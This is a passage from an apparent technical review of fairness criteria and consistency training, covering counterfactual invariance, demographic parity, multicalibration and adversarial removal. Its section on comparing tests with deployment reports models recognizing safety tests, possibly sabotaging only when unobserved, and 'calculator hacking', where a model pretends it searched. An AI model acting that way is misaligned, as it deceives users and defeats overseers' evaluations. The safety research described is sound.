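These results count against requiring sameness everywhere, whether between matched inputs or between group averages. A developer who equalized how often a model says that men and women are subject to the draft would make it wrong about one of them. Equalized odds avoids this error because it compares only cases with the same correct answer. A developer who trains on matched pairs can also avoid it by requiring the same output only where the difference between the inputs is irrelevant, as Demir and colleagues do. Both remedies require someone to decide the correct answer, and some of the benchmark's answers are open to dispute. For example, one set of questions assumes that underrepresented groups deserve extra recruitment efforts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose benchmarks that fit their own values.

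### Comparing tests with deployment

Safety testing is a current case where true pairs are unavailable. The cue is whether a language model is in a test or in real use, and developers want it to behave the same way in both. But a test conversation can't also be a real one, and each real conversation after release happens only once, so developers compare how often the model misbehaves in each setting.

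Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the two settings as similar as possible in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). To forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4, they took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies. After the release, the same grader examined GPT-5.4's real conversations. These were new conversations, so individual simulated replies had no real counterparts. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

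| Misbehavior | Simulation | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for this model. Over three releases, though, predicted and actual rates correlated closely (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The researchers also made forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts, which covered only forbidden content such as hate and harassment. For changes of that size in those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from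 the difficult prompts.

The simulation did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where behavior had changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8.

To trace the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggests they came more from differences between the simulated and real software, such as the available tools, than from changes in what users asked. This check is close to a paired comparison, and it located a problem that the overall rates couldn't.

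Ordinary safety tests are a poor substitute for real traffic because models can recognize them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts, labeled at least 98.9% of those from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. According to the paper, OpenAI now uses such simulations in its safety reviews, alongside targeted tests. Simulations can easily miss rare failures, since a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

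In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) faced a harder version of the problem when they tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. To check how realistic the simulation was, they took tasks from their colleagues' real use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran them in the simulated workplace. They showed three Claude models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

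The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. Unprompted, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they note that a model might attempt it only when confident it would not be caught. They also had no record of the same high-stakes tasks in real use, so they could not even compare rates for the behavior they cared about most.

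### Choosing the groups and the criterion

The main objection to group statistics is that someone must choose the groups and decide what else to hold equal. At Berkeley, a gap appears among all applicants but not within departments. In the OpenAI study, the typical category's misbehavior rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so the result can depend on which weeks a researcher compares.

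Choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds is harder still, because the two usually conflict. Suppose a lender approves a share t of the people who would repay and a share f of those who would default, in both groups alike. If a share b₁ of Group 1 and b₂ of Group 2 would repay, then

gap in approval rates = (t − f) × (b₁ − b₂)

For Lender E, the gap is (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.21, the difference between 76% and 55%. It closes only if the groups repay at the same rate or if t equals f, which means the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as reliable borrowers.

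Lender P closes the gap by being stricter with Group 1 and more lenient with Group 2. It then approves 80% of reliable borrowers in Group 1 and 95% in Group 2. Overall, it approves 55 fewer reliable borrowers than Lender E and 45 more people who default. But Lender E doesn't satisfy *predictive parity*, another criterion that Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe, which requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in each group. Among Lender E's approved applicants, 95% repay in Group 1 and 82% in Group 2.

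Hardt and colleagues used the credit-score data to calculate how the choice of rule would affect profits for a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of avoiding default. One cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than white ones. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

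The choice of criterion depends largely on whether the developer trusts the recorded outcomes. Equalized odds treats them as correct, though Hardt and colleagues warn that they may be unreliable or biased, as arrest records can be. Demographic parity ignores recorded outcomes, so errors in them can't affect it, but it also ignores real differences in who would repay a loan.

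## Whether equal averages imply equal treatment of each input

A developer who has no matched pairs can still equalize a group statistic, but this does not guarantee that the model will treat each input the same whatever the cue. A model can satisfy a group criterion exactly and still reverse its output on every input when the cue changes. Under certain causal assumptions, a model that ignores the cue on every input does satisfy a group criterion, though which one depends on how the data arose.

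### What ignoring the cue implies for groups

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the instance-level target in causal terms. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the cue had taken the value z and all else had stayed fixed. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* if, except in cases of probability zero,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the cue

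Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a review should not change a model's estimate of how much the reviewer liked the meal. Ordinary data doesn't include the second review, so nobody can check directly whether the estimate would change. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which conditions on measurable group statistics an invariant model must satisfy.

The answer depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Suppose a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will receive. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. The cue is the review's sentiment, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. Suppose instead that a model predicts a film's star rating from a review. The reviewer's opinion shaped the words, so the label causes the text. The cue is genre, and replacing Adam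 Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, a romance actor, should not change the prediction.

In both cases the cue can help prediction for reasons unrelated to the task. People who buy books might write happier reviews and also click "helpful" more often. Fans of romantic comedies might give every film more stars than horror fans do. An invariant model can't exploit these patterns, because it can use only the part of the text that the cue doesn't affect. Veitch and colleagues prove that its predictions then have these properties:

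- If the text causes the label, and the cue and label share a common cause but did not influence which examples entered the data, the predictions are independent of the cue. This is demographic parity.
- If the label causes the text, the predictions are independent of the cue among examples with the same true label. This is equalized odds.

Equalized odds also follows in some cases where the text causes the label but the correlation comes from how someone selected the data.

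Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when the groups' true rates differ, as they did for the lenders. Suppose 70% of romance reviews and 40% of comedy reviews are positive. A reasonably accurate model that ignores genre satisfies equalized odds but labels a larger share of romance reviews positive, which violates demographic parity. To close that gap without changing what it learns from the rest of the text, the model would have to use genre, scoring a romance review lower than an otherwise identical comedy review. A penalty for violating demographic parity can therefore teach a model to rely on genre.

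For people, treating matched inputs alike implies equal group averages only if the groups are also comparable. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when there is no confounding, meaning no hidden common cause. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, illustrate this assumption with law school applicants. If the men who applied had been born female, they would have to resemble, as a group, the women who actually applied. In the 1950s, many of those men would never have attended college as women, so they would have had no grades to compare. Even if birth sex is effectively random in the whole population, it need not be random among applicants. An invariant model's average predictions could then differ between the men and women in the data.

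### Equal rates with every output reversed

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a simple example of why equal averages don't imply equal treatment of each input. The cue is 0 or 1, a fair coin also gives 0 or 1, and the output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, which is 1 when they differ.

| Cue | Coin | Output | Output if the cue had been different |
|---|---|---|---|
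| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 1 half the time in each group, so demographic parity holds exactly, but changing the cue reverses the output in every row. For example, a lender could approve men with even application numbers and women with odd ones. It would approve half of each group, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they been the other sex.

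The coin can be a hidden feature of the input, such as the application number, or real randomness, and the difference matters for models that sample their answers. When it is a feature that the model reads, comparing probabilities input by input reveals the unequal treatment. A man with application number 12 has a 100% chance of approval, while a woman with the same number has a 0% chance. Their chances look equal only when averaged over application numbers.

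### How much disagreement equal rates allow

Fawkes and Evans also calculate how often the two outputs in a pair can differ when the group rates are equal. Suppose a model shows a yes-or-no behavior, such as refusing a request, on a share p of inputs with the cue and the same share without it. For each input, the model may show the behavior in both cases, only with the cue, only without it, or in neither case. Let λ be the share of inputs on which it shows the behavior in both cases.

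| Shows the behavior without the cue | Shows the behavior with the cue | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | λ |
| Yes | No | p − λ |
| No | Yes | p − λ |
| No | No | 1 − 2p + λ |

The first two rows add up to p, as do the first and third. The model behaves the same way on both members of a pair in the first and last rows, so

agreement = λ + (1 − 2p + λ) = 1 − 2p + 2λ

No share can be negative, so λ is at least the larger of 0 and 2p − 1, and at most p. Putting these limits into the formula shows that agreement can be anywhere from |1 − 2p| to 1.

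At p = 0.5, equal rates are compatible with any level of agreement from 0% to 100%. The XOR example is the case where λ = 0. At p = 0.01, agreement is at least 98%. The imaginary Model B has error rates of 20% and agreement of 60%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates.

Equal rates therefore reveal little about whether a model treats matched prompts alike when a behavior is common. When the behavior is rare, equal rates limit disagreements to a small share of pairs, but this can be falsely reassuring. At p = 0.01, a model might misbehave on 10 of 1,000 clean prompts and on the wrapped versions of 10 others. It then behaves the same way on both prompts in 98% of pairs, but every instance of misbehavior depends on the cue.

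For unequal rates p and q, the same calculation puts agreement between |1 − p − q| and 1 − |p − q|. Equalizing the rates makes perfect agreement possible, but it doesn't raise the minimum unless the sum of the rates also changes. With rates of 50% and 30%, agreement lies between 20% and 80%, and moving both rates to 40% changes the range to between 20% and 100%. When the behavior is rare, high agreement is guaranteed whether or not the rates are equal. For example, rates of 0.5% and 1.5% guarantee at least 98% agreement, as do two rates of 1%.

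### Exact invariance as a special case

For any given p strictly between 0 and 1, many values of λ produce the same group rates, but only λ = p makes every pair agree. A value of λ picked at random from its range would have zero chance of equaling p. Fawkes and Evans prove a general version of this result for models with discrete variables. Among the causal models that satisfy all the independence conditions implied by invariance, the invariant ones have measure zero, which means a random draw from a continuous range would almost never produce one. They also prove that independence conditions alone guarantee no minimum level of agreement, and the 98% figure above required also knowing that the behavior was rare.

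These results concern exact invariance and models picked at random, but a developer may accept approximate invariance. At p = 0.5, if λ were equally likely to be anywhere in its range, 5% of models would agree on at least 95% of pairs. Training also doesn't pick models at random. The results show that equal rates don't imply invariance, but they don't predict how often training will produce approximate invariance.

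They also show that in almost all discrete causal models, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that depend solely on variables the cue doesn't affect. If the cue affects every variable, an invariant model must give every input the same output.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, reach a similar conclusion about college admissions. In their example, the college sees only an applicant's race and test score, and race affects the score through educational opportunity. Suppose the applicant most likely to be admitted has a 90% chance. If her race had been different, she would have had some probability of getting each possible score. Counterfactual fairness requires her average chance of admission over those scores to be 90% as well. Nobody's chance is higher than 90%, so everyone in the other group must have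 exactly that chance. Applying the same requirement to the rest of her own group gives them 90% too, so the college has to admit applicants by lottery. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that other policies could produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

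Equal averages imply equal treatment of each input only when a change of group or cue has an exactly regular effect. If a change of race always shifted the score by the same amount, the college could use two cut-offs that differ by that amount. In Kusner and colleagues' red-car example, the insurer could correct its prices because group membership raised every driver's taste for red cars equally. Fawkes and Evans describe a cue that adds 2 to a number when the output depends only on whether the number is odd or even, so the cue never changes the output. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such regularities to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores differently.

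Many paired prompts carry a much smaller risk of producing a constant model, which gives the same output for every input. Adding a user's opinion to a question leaves the question intact, so a model can answer from the question alone. The risk returns when the cue is something like the writer's upbringing, which might influence every word they write.

### Whether a group penalty reduces flips anyway

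Veitch and colleagues tested whether closing group gaps makes a model more consistent in practice, though it isn't guaranteed to. They trained BERT, an early language model, to classify texts, adding one of two penalties based on MMD, the distance between distributions defined earlier. The *marginal* penalty compares the model's predictions across the two cue groups, which pushes toward demographic parity. The *conditional* penalty does so separately for each true label, which pushes toward equalized odds. Neither penalty uses matched pairs, which the researchers made only for testing.

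The first test used Amazon clothing reviews. The researchers added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words, turning "the" into "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", and resampled the reviews so that the suffix helped predict whether the rating was high. Swapping the suffixes produced an exact counterpart for every review. According to their theorem, the conditional penalty is the right one here because the reviewer's opinion causes the text. The predicted label flipped on as few as 1.4% of pairs with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Making the marginal penalty strong enough to improve consistency also reduced accuracy.

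The second test used real sentiment as the cue. In one task, the model predicted whether readers found a review helpful. The text causes the label there, so the marginal penalty fits. In the other, the model predicted whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag, where the label causes the text. The researchers made approximate pairs by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. On both tasks, the penalty that fit the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. The marginal penalty made predictions on the clothing task more sensitive.

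The training data for that task may explain why. By design, the tag appeared on 70% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. A model that recognized clothing accurately without using sentiment would predict the tag more often for negative reviews. The marginal penalty grows with that difference, and a model can reduce the difference by using sentiment, as in the film example above.

The right penalty also helped when the correlation between cue and label changed. On the helpfulness task, a model trained without a penalty fell below chance accuracy when the researchers reversed the correlation. Models trained with the right penalty lost less accuracy, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. In another test, the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "not" were the cue. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy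 on the worst-performing combination of label and cue, while the marginal penalty did not improve it. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label.

These results are encouraging for developers who lack matched pairs, but the cues were simple. A network can probably learn to ignore a suffix more easily than to make errors that cancel out. Swapping adjectives also tests only some of the ways sentiment can change a text.

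Causal researchers often rule out such canceling by assuming *faithfulness*, the condition that causal effects never cancel so exactly that no statistical dependence remains. The XOR example violates it. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, adopt the assumption and show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group criterion that depends on the setting. For example, suppose race affects whether police record a crime but not whether someone commits it. A predictor of recorded crime is then counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. In other settings the matching criterion is equalized odds or calibration, which requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same average outcomes in each group. In experiments, they built counterfactually fair predictors and found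 almost no gap between groups on the matching criterion. This supports the inference from individuals to groups, but they did not test the reverse by training for equal group statistics and then checking individuals.

Faithfulness is also harder to defend for a model that a developer has trained to close a gap. The usual defense is that effects are unlikely to cancel exactly by chance, but a penalty on the gap rewards a model for canceling effects as much as for ignoring the cue. Silva (2024) makes a related point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, describing enforcing demographic parity as "akin to creating an unfaithful distribution".

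### The claim that the two criteria are equivalent

Silva was replying to Rosenblatt and Witter, who argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that the individual and group criteria amount to the same thing, and offer a proof in each direction. The proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity is sound if the hidden traits behind the predictions are independent of group membership, and Silva accepts it for that special case. He notes that the implication can fail when a predictor uses features that differ between groups without being effects of group membership.

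The dispute is mainly about whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that a trivial change turns a predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. In their proof, they declare the predictor's output to be a hidden trait of the person. Demographic parity makes this "trait" independent of group membership, as a hidden trait should be. The new predictor outputs the trait, which doesn't change when the person's group is changed, so the prediction stays the same.

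The lender that uses application numbers shows the proof's error. It approves a woman with number 7, so under this construction "approved" becomes one of her hidden traits. The proof then changes her sex to male and keeps that trait fixed, but the lender would have rejected a man with number 7. Her approval was an effect of her sex, and the proof treats it as a cause that her sex couldn't influence. A trait can be independent of group membership across a population and still be affected by it in individual people. Silva describes the same error as confusing a mathematical construct with a hidden variable that has a causal meaning.

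Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that Nilforoshan and colleagues had shown that a predictor satisfying demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair under a given causal model. They say they may build their own causal model because nobody has specified one in their setting. Their theorem is then true of the model they invented, but that doesn't help the applicant, whose treatment depends on how the lender really decides. Without the true causal model, we don't know whether the predictor is counterfactually fair.

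Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments also fit poorly with the claim. On the law-school data, they compared three methods. One was the method of Kusner and colleagues that estimates a student's hidden knowledge. The other two were simpler and adjusted each student's score according to rank or relative position within a group. All three appeared to satisfy demographic parity, yet the first ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently from the other two. Rosenblatt and Witter found this surprising, but it is what one would expect if demographic parity largely leaves open how a model treats each individual.

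Silva's own counterexample resembles one of those simple methods. Suppose a college scores each applicant by how many standard deviations they are above or below their group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the adjusted scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Whether an applicant with an adjusted score of 2 would have received the same score in the other group depends on the correlation between the score each person has and the score they would have had in the other group. If the correlation is 1, the applicant would also have scored 2 there, but if it is 0.5, their expected score there is only 1. Nobody observes both scores for one person, so no data can determine the correlation.

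Demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness under some strong assumptions. In Silva's example, for instance, if group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount, a linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity must depend only on what remains after removing the shift. That result depends mostly on the causal assumption. Even after Silva's reply, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites Rosenblatt and Witter's results as showing the broader claim that the two criteria are equivalent.

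### When similar treatment produces equal averages

Even without a causal model, Dwork and colleagues can say when treating individuals fairly leads to equal group averages. Under their similarity condition, two people's chances can differ by no more than the distance between them. They ask how far apart two groups' average chances can be under this condition.

The answer involves the *earthmover distance*, the least work needed to make one group's makeup match the other's. Work is the share of people moved times the distance they move. Suppose strong and weak applicants are 0.5 apart, and 60% of Group 1 and 80% of Group 2 are strong. Matching the groups means moving 20% of Group 1 from weak to strong, so the earthmover distance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

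Dwork and colleagues prove that when the condition uses total variation, the gap between the groups' rates for any outcome can't exceed this number. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some permitted policy reaches the limit. Here a lender could approve strong applicants 90% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time. It would then approve 70% of Group 1 and 80% of Group 2, a gap of exactly 0.1.

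The upper limit comes from pairing each member of Group 1 with a member of Group 2 so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The similarity condition limits the gap in each pair to the distance between its members, so the average gap can't exceed the average distance. If clean and wrapped prompts count as identical, that distance is zero, so matching every pair also equalizes the averages.

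When groups differ greatly, the condition guarantees little. In one of the paper's examples, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and credit scores divide everyone into two clusters. The low-score cluster contains 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. If the clusters are a distance of 1 apart, the earthmover distance between the two groups is 0.8. An advertiser could show its better loan offer to 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority without treating any two similar people differently.

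Requiring demographic parity as well could force the advertiser to treat nearly everyone alike, whatever their credit score. Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise that requires equal averages between groups and keeps the similarity condition within each group. It relaxes the condition across groups by matching minority members to majority members so that the total distance between them is small. This still protects against a firm that meets its quota by deliberately choosing unqualified minority applicants.

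## What a model can hide under each target

Training can correct a fault only if the fault changes the training score. For the 1,000 questions asked with and without the user's opinion, the aggregate target is the gap between the two error rates, and the paired target is the number of questions on which the answer changes. We assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so that chance doesn't affect the counts.

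Some faults change both scores. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 plain questions wrong, and adding the user's opinion turns 200 of its right answers into wrong ones. The error rate rises from 20% to 40%, and the answers differ in 200 pairs.

Matching every pair on these prompts also equalizes the averages, so the aggregate target can't detect anything that the paired target misses. It can do so only when a developer compares other groups or uses inputs for which nobody has written a pair.

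### Errors that cancel

Model B changes 400 answers, yet its error rate is 20% in both groups. In subset targeting, too, equal rates hide how an advertiser chooses individuals. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a model meant to reproduce a population's opinions may match the national distribution and still be wrong about every subgroup, because the errors cancel. For example, the model could overstate support for a policy by 10 points among younger people and understate it by 10 points among an equal number of older people.

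Checking several attributes one at a time doesn't solve the problem. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population in which race and gender are independent and evenly split, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
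| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity for race and for gender while rejecting every black woman and every white man. Comparing only people with the same true label doesn't help if that label is independent of both attributes. Kearns and colleagues call this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

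The fault shows up for every person in pairs that change only race or only gender. It doesn't show up in pairs that change both at once, because the classifier accepts both the black man and the white woman being compared.

Model B's errors could follow the same pattern. Suppose 500 of the questions are about medicine and 500 about law. The model misses 200 medical questions only when the user gives an opinion, and 200 legal questions only when the user doesn't. Its error rate is 20% with or without an opinion and 20% in each subject, but 40% on medical questions with an opinion.

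According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments have found that standard fairness methods often satisfy a criterion for each attribute separately but leave substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

### Equal statistics across very many groups

As a remedy, Kearns and colleagues propose comparing many more groups. They can't include every group, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. So they choose a class of rules, such as all combinations of protected attributes, and require nearly equal rates for every group that one of these rules picks out. A group's unfairness is its share of the population multiplied by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. In the example, it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for black women and zero for women as a whole.

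Finer groups bring the aggregate target closer to the paired one. To see this, divide the 1,000 questions into groups, count how much the number of errors changes in each group when the user gives an opinion, and add up the sizes of those changes. For Model B:

- With all questions in one group, the total is 0.
- With medicine and law as separate groups, it is 200 + 200 = 400.
- With one question per group, it is again 400, and each changed answer counts separately, as in the paired target.

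The second total depends on a lucky choice of groups. If each topic had contained 100 changes in each direction, the changes would have cancelled and the total for the two topics would have been 0. Changes are guaranteed not to cancel only when each group contains a single question.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, loosen the similarity condition by requiring similar treatment only on average over each of many sets of pairs. This becomes the original condition when every set contains a single pair. Like the instance-level loss term, their method measures the difference within each pair before averaging, so opposite changes can't cancel. A small average can still hide large differences in a few pairs. For example, if the average difference in a set is 0.02, at most 10% of its pairs can differ by 0.2 or more. The method needs similarity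 judgments for only a random sample of pairs.

*Multicalibration* applies the same idea to predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 70% of the members who receive a score of 70% have the predicted outcome. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that a lender can satisfy this by giving everyone in a group the group's average. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in a group would repay. A score of 50% for all 1,000 is perfectly calibrated. But if 400 of the applicants have steady jobs and 360 of those would repay, the score is far below the 90% repayment rate of people with steady jobs.

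Multicalibration requires calibration for every sufficiently large group in a rich collection of overlapping groups, such as all those a short decision tree can pick out. If "applicants with steady jobs" is in the collection, the lender can't give them the average. As the groups become finer, each score approaches the person's own probability of repaying, so people with equal chances get nearly equal scores.

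Unlike demographic parity, multicalibration lets a model reflect real differences between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A predictor should be accurate within both populations, and forcing its predictions or error rates to match would make it less useful. They also prove that a developer can make an existing predictor multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. However, multicalibration is measured against recorded outcomes, so it doesn't correct for discrimination that shaped those records.

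Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report that their version of the method is part of hundreds of production models at Meta. They say earlier methods saw limited use partly because practitioners had to list the groups by hand, which they find difficult. Their version doesn't require such a list. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that experiments commonly use a fixed list of named groups, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that training on chosen groups can overlook others.

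*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to scores that estimate whether a language model's response has some property, such as containing a hallucination. If medicine is one of the groups, the scores must be right on average for medical questions. They could still be too high for wrapped medical prompts and too low for clean ones, unless those are also groups.

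### Why auditing so many groups is hard

Finding an unfairly treated group is difficult more because of the computation than the data. Thirty yes-or-no attributes can define over a billion groups. The sample needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the auditor still has to search the groups for the one treated unfairly.

Kearns and colleagues show that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to predicting the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes. In their example, guessing that the classifier rejects black women and accepts everyone else is right 75% of the time, while guessing from race alone or gender alone is right only 50% of the time. When a classifier accepts half the population, any unfairly treated group yields a rule that predicts its decisions better than chance, and any such rule yields an unfairly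 treated group, which is either the people it predicts the classifier will accept or those it predicts the classifier will reject.

Finding such a rule when no available rule fits the decisions perfectly is called *weak agnostic learning*. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method solves it in every case, even if the rules are simple combinations of attributes. The example suggests why, since a combination can matter when none of its parts does, and checking attributes one at a time then gives an auditor no hint about which combinations to try. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is equally hard in general.

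*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proved that auditing remains hard even when people's attributes follow bell curves and each group consists of everyone on one side of a flat boundary. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended this to boundaries that pass exactly through the center of the data, so that every group contains half the population. Assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard, they proved that with enough attributes, no efficient method can guarantee finding a group even 1% as unfair as the worst one. If the list of groups is short, an auditor can avoid this problem by checking them one by one.

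These are worst-case results, and ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues tested this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. They alternated between two algorithms, an "auditor" and a "learner". The auditor used regression to search for the group with the most unequal false positive rate, defining groups by weighted combinations of 18 attributes, most of them racial statistics. The learner then adjusted the classifier to reduce that inequality.

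The resulting classifiers ranged from 12% error with unfairness of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness. Labeling every community low-crime would have given 30% error. The experiment shows that useful classifiers can satisfy a demanding group standard, though "no unfairness" means that a regression-based search found none, and the researchers measured everything on the training data.

### Faults that leave every pair matched

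Neither target penalizes Model A for the 200 questions it gets wrong both with and without the user's opinion. They also don't penalize flattery or harmful replies that appear in response to both inputs in a pair. Africa and Mani warn that consistency training can entrench sycophancy a model already has.

Pairs also miss any cue that they don't vary. Suppose 500 of the questions are in fluent English and 500 contain mistakes typical of non-native speakers. The model gets 50 of the first kind and 150 of the second wrong, and it gives the same answers whether or not the user states an opinion. Its error rate is therefore 20% with and without the opinion, so it meets both the paired target and the aggregate target for stated opinions. If the developer recorded how each question was written, comparing the two kinds would show error rates of 10% and 30%, though not why they differ.

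A third kind of fault is one the score doesn't measure. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same reasoning problems in seven languages and kept pairs of responses in which both answers were correct. They split the written reasoning into steps and matched each step to the most similar one in the other language. They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is close to that of a direct translation.

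Across models and benchmarks, average step similarity ranged from 0.502 to 0.629, while a standard measure of whole-response similarity ranged from 0.770 to 0.857. The two measures use different scales, so the researchers also compared rankings. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-response similarity, 52 to 67% were outside the top quarter for step similarity. If the measures were unrelated, the figure would be 75%, so a high whole-response score is only weak evidence that the steps match.

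Some variation in reasoning is normal, and Sun and colleagues treat low similarity as a difference rather than a failure. They also found that responses to paraphrased English questions matched more closely than responses in different languages, so rewording alone doesn't explain the full difference. A developer who compares only final answers would count all these pairs as perfect matches. The developer can make the loss compare the reasoning or the model's internal activations too, but the written reasoning may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

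### What adversarial training leaves behind

Developers sometimes apply the aggregate target to a model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each input. They can use adversarial training, as Chen and colleagues did for object detection. A classifier, called the adversary, learns to predict the cue from the representation, while the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, learns to make that prediction fail. Once the adversary does no better than chance, the representations of the two groups seem indistinguishable.

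Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information from a model's representations. They trained small networks on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while training an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", to predict the attribute from the encoder's representations.

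In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race had fallen to 49.0%. The attacker, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on new tweets. The table compares attackers' accuracy with and without adversarial training.

| Task | Attribute | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
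| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Training removed some of the information in every case, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's score. The encoder is trained to hide information only from that adversary, and a newly trained classifier can find patterns the adversary missed. Elazar and Goldberg found signs that some of the remaining information came from rare words, which appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide their link to a group.

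Stronger adversaries removed more of the information, but no variant removed all of it. Training with five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, while with ten the network couldn't learn the task. The model might not use the information that remains, but the adversary's failure to recover it doesn't show that the model ignores it.

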